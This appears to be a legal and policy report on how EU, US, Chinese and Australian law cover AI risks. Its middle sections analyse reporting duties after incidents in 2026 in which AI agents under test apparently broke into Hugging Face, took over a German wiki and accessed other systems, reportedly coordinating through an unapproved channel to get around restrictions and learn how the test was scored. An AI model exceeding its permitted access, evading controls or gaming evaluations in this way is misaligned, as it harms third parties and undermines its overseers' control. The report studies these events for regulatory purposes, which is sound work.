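In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a national competition authority may examine whether a company complies with the GDPR, but must consult the data-protection authority and may not contradict its decisions. Judges might expect similar cooperation from the Commission.

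A dispute over search data could test this. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google's parent company, Alphabet, must share search records with competitors under the EU's Digital Markets Act. It concluded that its safeguards made users anonymous to those competitors. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* (2026) notes that national authorities could still disagree, even if Alphabet did everything the Commission asked. The same disagreement could arise if the Commission approved a way of sharing chatbot conversations with evaluators.

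A developer could also face two fines for one failure. Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion leaves its weights poorly protected, and thieves steal a model that contains personal data. The Commission could fine it up to €600 million under the AI Act, and a data-protection authority could fine it up to €400 million for weak security. If the authority also found a breach of the GDPR's basic principles, its maximum fine would rise to €800 million and the combined maximum to €1.4 billion, or 7% of turnover.

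The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, but the Court of Justice allows exceptions. In *bpost* (2022), the postal regulator and the competition authority had both brought proceedings against a Belgian postal company over the same discounts. The court said this could be lawful if the two laws pursued different aims, the company could foresee both proceedings, the authorities coordinated, and the total penalty was no heavier than the offence deserved. A court would probably accept two fines for the stolen model, since one law protects the people in the data and the other protects people the model might harm. The AI Act tells national authorities to take account of fines under other laws for the same conduct, but Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines on model developers, only requires fines to be proportionate.

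Data-protection authorities may soon impose fines more often. Draft EDPB guidelines from September 2026 would create a strong presumption in favour of a fine unless the breach was minor, according to Mondaq's *To Fine Or Not To Fine* (2026). An authority could normally combine the fine with a ban on processing (Hunton, *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on GDPR Fines and Other Corrective Powers*, 2026).

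### What the Digital Omnibus changes

One part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus amends the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The other part, which would amend the GDPR, was still a proposal in early December 2026.

The AI amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duties for models with systemic risk. They also ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The most important change for data protection is a new Article 4a, which lets companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems. According to Roccia, such use must be "strictly necessary" and have proper safeguards. A developer could rely on the article to check whether a recruitment tool discriminates against disabled applicants, but not to scan conversations for weapons requests.

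EU member governments agreed their position on the data-protection amendments on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They cannot begin negotiations with the European Parliament until it agrees its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Members of the Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments by October, many of which the Austrian privacy group noyb graded in its *Ranking* (2026).

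The most disputed proposal, a new Article 88bis, concerns the legal basis for using personal data in AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports noyb's view that the article would presume that AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using such data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy lawyer, called this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) describes the governments' aim more mildly, as clarifying the lawful bases while keeping appropriate safeguards. If noyb is right, a developer could more easily defend scanning but would still have to limit how much data it used and how long it kept that data.

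Evaluators might benefit more from a proposed Article 25a. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the article would add to the GDPR itself a rule on data with names replaced by codes, similar to the one in the EDPB's draft guidelines. The governments also want a clearer definition of scientific research, which might settle whether safety testing counts as research.

None of these proposals specifies how long a developer should keep conversations for investigators. A law that required companies to keep all of them would be hard to defend in court. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, even though its purpose was to fight serious crime. Those records showed who had contacted whom and when, but chatbot logs would also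 contain what people wrote.

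## Reporting duties tested on the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

Regulators can use their powers over an AI company only if they learn that something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and had said so publicly by 23 July. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

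Several other incidents came to light in the following weeks.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| OpenAI agents use RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers revealed it on 11 September |
| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki, a German site for software developers | 11 May to 2 July | Outside researchers revealed it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
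| OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI later acknowledged entering an Australian government data portal |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role within a week |

The researchers counted 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents on the German site (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 2026). Other developers have had similar problems. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent organisations that evaluate models (Punto Informatico).

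### Who must report what, and by when

| Rules | Status | What to report | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | A "serious incident" | The provider tells the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The signatory tells the same authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
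| California's SB 53 | Binding | A "critical safety incident" | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Almost the same as in California | The developer tells the new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
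| GDPR | Binding | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The controller tells the data-protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Binding | A data breach likely to cause someone serious harm | The organisation holding the data tells the Information Commissioner and the people affected | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |

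The time limits in the EU's code start when a company learns that its model was involved. The first report should give the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

In California, members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify individual companies.

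Under the GDPR, a breach is a security failure that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see it without permission. The organisation must also tell the people concerned if the breach puts them at high risk. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches.

The AI laws require the company whose model caused the incident to report it, while the data-protection laws require a report from the organisation that held the data, which is often the victim. In July the victim knew about the attack days before the developer understood its own role.

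### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the EU

The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* (2026). Both models almost certainly exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is less clear whether the attack did the kind of harm that makes an incident serious under the AI Act. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing code is probably not critical infrastructure. The attack could still qualify if it seriously harmed property or breached EU data-protection rules that protect a fundamental right. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, largely avoids this problem because it lists cyberattacks as an example of a serious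 cybersecurity breach.

Under the code, OpenAI had until 25 July to report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, so it seems to have met the deadline. He declined to describe the exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether the notification contained everything the code requires.

Anthropic also informed the Commission before going public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By then, about three months had passed since its earliest breach. Anthropic may still have met the deadline, which depends on when it found out that its models had reached real systems.

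The German wiki incident is a harder case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that it fits neither of the code's obvious categories, a security breach or serious harm. OpenAI had treated it as misalignment, not a security incident, and said that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Euronews, 2026).

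Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's on-the-record statement is the better evidence, and Euractiv may have been relying on its own earlier coverage. But he would not say when OpenAI filed the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. If OpenAI reported only after the researchers had published, the duty to report added little to what the Commission could read in the news.

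A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attack might not count as a "serious" incident, although a regulator would learn a lot from it.

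Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the reporting duty fairly narrowly. This is plausible, because the incident OpenAI reported promptly was also the most severe, and the victim had already made it public. On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment faster. The framework could help with cases like the wiki, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. For example, the Act would likely not require a report if an agent copied itself to an outside server and did no harm there. The code of practice probably would, because it counts a model's theft of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the code applies only to companies that have signed it.

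### The attack under American state law

California's SB 53 covers frontier models from the start of training, so the fact that the agents were under test would not have exempted OpenAI. OpenAI probably trained at least one of the two models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the law's cutoff for a frontier model. The attack may not have met the law's definition of an incident, though, because it injured nobody and fell far short of the threshold for a catastrophe.

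The only remaining rule that might apply is the one on deception that shows a greater catastrophic risk. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not have applied to OpenAI, because the test measured hacking ability rather than honesty.

It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They communicated through an unapproved channel, but getting around a control does not always deceive the person who set it. The attack did provide at least some evidence of greater catastrophic risk, because SB 53's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. A cautious lawyer would have advised OpenAI to report by 4 August, 15 days after it discovered its role, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence for not reporting. Any report it sent is confidential.

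The wiki incident is further from meeting the definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is probably right about California's law. The agents tried to get around some of their restrictions, but it would be difficult to show that writing on a disused website made a catastrophe materially more likely.

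If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report the Hugging Face attack. But New York copied California's definition, so OpenAI could have made the same argument that there was nothing to report. The proposed FRONTIER Act would remove that argument, because it does not require an injury.

### The attack under data-protection law

The GDPR applies to the attack only if the agents reached personal data, such as Hugging Face users' names, email addresses or private messages. If they did, Hugging Face had to report the breach to a data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, because Hugging Face decides how to use its customers' data. It knew about the attack by 16 July, so the deadline was 19 July at the latest, a day before OpenAI discovered its own role. The authority could therefore have been the first regulator to learn of the attack,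 although Hugging Face could not yet have told it who was responsible. Such notices are normally confidential, so Hugging Face could have sent one without any public announcement.

OpenAI had no duty under the GDPR to report a breach of another company's systems. Its position would have been different if the agents had copied users' details onto OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could have argued that nobody there had decided to collect this data, but once it knew it had the data, deciding to keep it would have required a legal basis.

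Australian law raises a similar question about the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A list of incidents that accompanies Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes OpenAI's agents opening the portal. If the portal held only statistics about how many people visited a doctor, the agents' access was not a notifiable breach. If the agents saw records of identifiable patients, the agency that ran the portal had to assess whether anyone was likely to suffer serious harm and, if so, tell the Information Commissioner and the patients.

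Again, the duty to report would fall on the victim. The agency may not have noticed anything unusual if the agents behaved like ordinary visitors, and Australian privacy law would not have required OpenAI to tell the agency. OpenAI could face a different complaint, because companies doing business in Australia must collect personal information only by lawful and fair means.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

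OpenAI notified the Commission, but the AI Act may not have required it to do so. Some lawyers think the Act did not apply to the attack because the models were still being tested. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. He relies on the exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development before release. He thinks it would be a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

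The Commission disagrees, though its statements differ somewhat. It told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Regnier said it could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). An unnamed official told Euronews that the Act became enforceable only after an escape that affected the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. These statements are compatible if developers' duties begin with training but the Commission does not enforce them until an incident affects the EU market.

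The best support for the Commission's view is in Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the duties began only when a model went on sale. The definition of systemic risk also refers to effects on the EU market, and Euronews reported that the attack affected customers in the EU.

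But the exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has released the model and doesn't mention effects. A test that goes badly is still a test. The Commission could point out that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". That probably won't help, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate attempt to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test environment.

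The Commission's case may be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the more advanced model. ABC Color describes only the more advanced model as unreleased, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. If OpenAI was selling it in the EU, the exemption for activity before release no longer covered it. OpenAI could reply that the tested version differed from the one on sale, because the testers had turned off the safeguards that normally stop it from carrying out high-risk tasks. A judge might consider that difference too small to matter, since both versions have largely the same abilities. For the unreleased model, Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better.

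Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had no clear consensus. He attributes the difficulty to the AI Act being product legislation, which focuses on when a company puts something on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that the current rules do not apply during research, testing or development and that this leaves Europeans unprotected.

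If the lawyers are right, the law applies least to the models most likely to cause this kind of incident, because developers usually test their most capable models before release, sometimes without safeguards. The Commission has good reason to resist that result but may need to ask legislators to change the exemption. If a company challenged a decision against it, the EU courts would make the final ruling.

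Timing is also a problem, because the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). All the incidents in the table above happened before then. A company could argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct that carried no fine at the time. This argument is weaker for failures that continued after 2 August, such as a still-unreported incident or an uncorrected risk assessment.

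### The investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen had told the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether their models ran in environments they could not escape. The panel's experts warned her that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

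*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, reports that the Commission sent each company two requests in total and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that the Commission had asked both companies in October about the breaches. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean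 that either company had broken the law.

Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission might get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not need to show that an escaped agent was a product on the market, but it would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied before the agent escaped.

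Politics may also influence the decision. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An anonymous EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The Commission can keep asking questions with little political risk, but a fine or a withdrawal order would carry more.

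American investigators are relying on laws older and more general than SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. According to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October. These are orders for documents that a court can enforce. The FTC might have a deception case if a company told customers that its tests were secure when it knew they weren't, but the FTC has no general power to decide whether a model is safe.

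A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law punishes people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff knew about the attack at the time. The statute lets owners and lessees of the affected computers or data sue, so the nonprofit may also have to show that it suffered a loss itself, which would be easier for Hugging Face to prove.

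In Australia, the Information Commissioner can investigate how an agency protected patients' records and how a company obtained them, but would have little to investigate if the portal the agents accessed held only statistics. Australia has no body like the AI Office that could ask OpenAI how it tests and contains its agents.

### An attack that touches no personal data

If the agents had reached only software and model weights at Hugging Face, and no personal data, Hugging Face would have had no duty under the GDPR to report the attack. No data-protection authority could have investigated it or issued orders. The duties under the AI Act and its code would have been almost the same. The attack could not have put OpenAI in breach of data-protection rules, so whether it counted as a serious incident under the Act would have depended on harm to property. The code would still have called for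 a report within five days.

In practice, the AI Office would then have depended on OpenAI for information, and OpenAI could report nothing until it discovered what its agents had done. In July, OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended, even though Hugging Face had already announced that it was a victim. If the victim had been a smaller organisation that never noticed, OpenAI might have taken much longer. At the German wiki, the agents were active for almost two months.

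The EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2) partly fills this gap. It requires medium-sized and large cloud companies, hospitals, energy suppliers and many other organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, whether or not it involves personal data. Hugging Face rents out computing power as well as hosting files, so it probably counts as a cloud company. But the warning goes to national cybersecurity authorities, which may have no reason to suspect an AI agent or to tell the AI Office. A small laboratory that makes DNA to order might not be covered, even though an agent that took over its machines could do far more harm than one that read a list of email addresses.

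## Which instruments cover which risks

The table below sets the six pathways to catastrophe against eight groups of instruments, as they stood in early December 2026. It uses four marks:

- Named: a binding duty describes this kind of harm from AI in its own words.
- Indirect: a binding duty doesn't mention the harm, but its terms cover part of it.
- Non-binding: only a promise, a recommendation or a treaty not yet in force deals with it.
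- None: nothing in the instrument deals with it.

| Risk pathway | EU AI Act and code | US state frontier laws | China's rules | US export controls | Council of Europe convention | Weapons treaties | US-China commitments | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | Indirect | Named | Indirect | Indirect | Non-binding | Indirect | None | None |
| Cyberattack | Indirect | Named | Indirect | Indirect | Non-binding | None | Non-binding | Indirect |
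| Loss of control | Indirect | Named | Non-binding | None | Non-binding | None | Non-binding | None |
| Military escalation | None | None | None | Indirect | None | None | Non-binding | None |
| Concentration of power | Indirect | None | Indirect | None | Non-binding | None | None | Indirect |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Indirect | None | Indirect | None | Non-binding | None | None | Indirect |

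Each cell shows the strongest mark the texts support, and lawyers could dispute several of them. Instruments get no marks for side effects. Chip controls, for example, reduce the number of companies that could lose control of a large model, but they don't require anyone to keep a model under control. The weapons treaties here include Security Council Resolution 1540.

Only three of the 48 cells contain a binding duty that names the risk. All three are in American state law, and only California's is in force. The EU has none because Article 55 of the AI Act refers only to "systemic risks". The code of practice names CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but it is voluntary. The Council of Europe convention covers threats to human rights in general, so it is marked in every row except military escalation, but as non-binding until it takes effect.

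### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The state laws cover weapons misuse as "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The EU definition covers it under "public health". China's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, which would include instructions for an attack. American export rules require a licence for anything the seller knows is going to a chemical or biological weapons programme. The weapons treaties ban the weapons but don't mention help from an AI model. The US-China cell is empty because only Bessent has described a plan to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

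The state laws cover cyberattacks only if the model acts without "meaningful human oversight". The EU definition covers them as harm to "public security". China's cybersecurity law forbids supplying programs designed to break into networks, and since 2022 the United States has required export licences for some hacking software. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data from intruders, whether human or not. The US-China incident channel might cover an attack by a runaway agent.

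Only the state laws and EU law have binding rules that cover loss of control. The state laws describe it as "evading the control" of the developer or user, and EU law covers it as a systemic risk. Under the Chinese standard for chatbots, developers should watch for models that copy or modify themselves, but the standard sets no test for this. The US-China channel is marked in this row for the same reason as in the row above.

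### Military escalation

Military escalation is the risk these instruments cover least. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, the convention excludes national defence, and the GDPR does not cover national security. The state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity, and the Chinese rules apply to services for the public.

Export controls are the only instrument marked as binding, because American companies need a licence to sell many kinds of technology to a "military end user" in China. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, the tools to make them and support from Americans, and that China responded with controls of its own. The American rules limit what China's army can buy but don't restrict how either country's army uses AI. They may also make escalation more likely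 if they leave each side more afraid of falling behind.

The non-binding mark is based on the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting would not be enough for a mark by itself, because there is no published joint text.

Armed forces also have internal rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous weapons. But the department can change its own directive. A system that only recommends attacks also does not count as an autonomous weapon, even though an officer with two minutes to accept or reject a recommendation may rely on it as heavily as on one.

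### Concentration of power

This row contains more binding law than you would expect from the American definitions of catastrophic risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment and manipulative techniques that cause people significant harm. These bans apply to governments as well as companies. From December 2027, AI systems intended to influence elections will count as high-risk, so they will need risk management and human oversight.

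None of these provisions mentions a seizure of power, so the mark is only "Indirect". They also exclude systems used only for national security, and a government entrenching itself would probably claim that purpose. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data to monitor political opponents, but it has the same exception.

China's measures restrain companies but protect the government's hold on power. They forbid companies to use advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to create a monopoly. They also ban content that incites people to subvert state power and require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

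The Council of Europe convention comes closest to naming the risk, because Article 5 protects the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions. Its mark would change to "Named" once it took effect. Even then, no instrument in the table would clearly cover a company that became dominant lawfully, by building a much better model than anyone else's. Competition law might apply if the company abused its position.

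### Gradual loss of human influence

Several binding rules also address this pathway, but most protect people from individual machine decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems from December 2027, requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand and override them. It also mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people some protection against decisions made by a machine alone.

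No rule in the table requires an institution to keep the ability to work without AI. A benefits office, for example, could satisfy both articles by putting an official in charge of every AI recommendation and leaving her free to reject any of them. Ten years later, the office might have nobody left who could assess a claim without the system, and the official would have little basis for rejecting its advice.

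People can also become dependent on AI without any official decision. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better in the practice sessions, but after losing access to the tutor they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used it. A tutor that only answers questions would probably fall outside both European articles. China's measures come closer to covering this case, because they require companies to keep minors from relying too heavily on generative AI.

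### What the mapping studies counted

Researchers have tried to find gaps more systematically by classifying large numbers of documents. The biggest such project is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which as of 23 March 2026 covered more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other texts from CSET's AGORA archive. A language model classified each document by the risks it covers, the industries it applies to, its legal status and several other features.

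*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted the method on more than 950 documents. According to CSET, the researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small sample for judging how well a model will perform on more than 950, and a systematic validation is still under way.

Of the 24 risks on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map, the least covered include the welfare of AI systems, dangerous interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work, and the centralisation of power. Security flaws in AI systems are covered most. "Governance failure" also came near the top, but the researchers warn that the model used to classify the documents misapplied this category, tending to find coverage wherever a document used the language of governance. Most of the documents are American government proposals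 in English, so the map is a poor guide to the rest of the world (MIT AI Risk Initiative).

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower sample from the same project, consisting of 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk, a document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly, and 3 if it set out clear measures against it, which usually took at least a paragraph.

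| Risk category in the study | Documents that mention it | Documents with clear measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Centralisation of power | 21 | 1 |

For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it contained clear measures against it. Only 3% of the documents mentioned centralisation of power, and only one set out measures against it. The figures for the cyberattacks and weapons category are less certain, because an appendix swaps its description with the one for fraud.

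Military escalation has no category of its own. More documents mentioned national security than any other industry (415 of 684), but a document about buying AI for the army would count even if it did nothing to prevent a war.

Counting the documents that mention an industry or a risk does not measure protection. Hung and colleagues compared their results with ratings by 272 experts, who judged finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks. Fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mentioned finance. But banks already follow extensive rules on fraud, lending and computer failures, and AGORA leaves out most general laws of this kind. The study also gives a bill that never passed the same weight as an executive order in force, so a high count could mean that Congress debated a risk for years without acting on it.

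For the World Internet Conference's November 2026 index, researchers checked 24 countries against 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a regulator has statutory powers over AI. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. Accountability was the weakest of the six broader areas, with 27% of ratings in the top two tiers, compared with 51% for institutions and organisation. Five countries reached the top two tiers on controlling how companies deploy AI, and six did on reporting incidents and near misses.

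This method comes closer to measuring protection because some ratings depend on what officials have done. To reach the top two tiers on deployment control, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. But a restriction imposed for privacy reasons could count as much as one imposed to prevent a pandemic. EU regulations also count separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one law can improve three countries' ratings. The index excludes military AI, so like the American study it can't measure the row of the table with the least coverage.

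The forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 instruments against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64. With the risks grouped into eight categories, 58% of the instrument-category pairs showed no coverage, and only 2% had provisions backed by enforcement. The scores are one person's judgements, made before the European Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

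In the post, the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also scored 2.3 for alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. The higher score is plausible as a measure of detail, since companies know their own models best. But a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### Three kinds of gap

An empty cell in the table means there is no rule. The clearest example is in systems that warn of a nuclear attack, where no binding agreement between the United States and China limits how far either country may rely on AI to interpret radar and satellite data.

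Other gaps appear where a rule exists but officials lack the power to act on it. California's SB 53 explicitly covers loss of control, but if a model began to evade its developer's control, the state could only receive a report and later seek a penalty. More detailed definitions would not help, because the state has no power to stop the model.

The last kind of gap is the hardest to see, because a rule exists and regulators have the power to enforce it, but nobody has shown that the measure it requires works. For example, from December 2027 regulators will be able to penalise a company that sells a high-risk system without the proper provision for human oversight that Article 14 requires. But in 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and found evidence that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect. They tend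 to accept bad recommendations and sometimes override good ones. A company could therefore comply fully with Article 14 even if the people overseeing its system have little real control over it.

Legislators can close the first of the three gaps with a new rule, and the second with new powers and enough staff to use them. For the third, researchers need to run experiments, for instance by giving officials AI recommendations that contain deliberate errors and counting how many errors the officials catch.

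### AI law or other law

Legislators could fill these gaps by broadening AI statutes or changing older bodies of law. The better choice depends largely on who can prevent the harm. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to each organisation's actual control over models, permissions and applications, and legislators could use the same test to choose between laws.

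By that test, loss of control belongs in AI law. Before release, only the developer can examine a model and decide what it may access. Computer-crime statutes usually apply only if someone meant to break into a system, and product-liability law applies only after damage has occurred. The obvious reforms are therefore changes to AI statutes, such as narrowing the EU AI Act's exemption for testing or letting an American regulator halt a developer's dangerous internal use of a model.

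Preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons requires both AI law and biosecurity law. AI law can require developers to test their models and make them refuse dangerous requests, but it does little about small biology models or open weights that someone has already downloaded. Biosecurity rules apply later, when an attacker needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks protect people whichever AI model the attacker used, if any. They are still voluntary in many countries, so making them compulsory would close a large gap without regulating AI.

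In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that DNA screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Biosecurity regulators will therefore need to follow progress in AI even if their rules never mention it.

Arms control suits military escalation better than civilian regulation does, because a civilian AI regulator has no access to command centres and governments are unlikely to grant it any. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could make a similar binding promise about military AI that malfunctions or acts without authorisation. They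 would not need inspectors, because both would benefit from sending the warning.

A limit on how armies use AI would be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. An army could use a software update to remove a human from the chain of decisions after the inspectors left, so notification is a more realistic start than a ban.

Constitutional law offers better protection than a developer's safety framework against a government that would use AI to keep power. Courts, elections and parliamentary control of budgets limit rulers directly. These limits have worked partly because a ruler who wants to arrest his opponents needs police officers willing to do it. AI systems could remove that check. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents, particularly those working for governments, should be designed to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must. A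 constitution or statute could require this of any AI that the police or army uses.

AI agents that refuse illegal orders would not stop a government that changed the law first. Constitutional limits apply mainly to the state, so competition law would have to deal with a dominant AI company. AI law still has a role, because outsiders could not tell whether an agent would refuse an illegal order unless someone had tested it.

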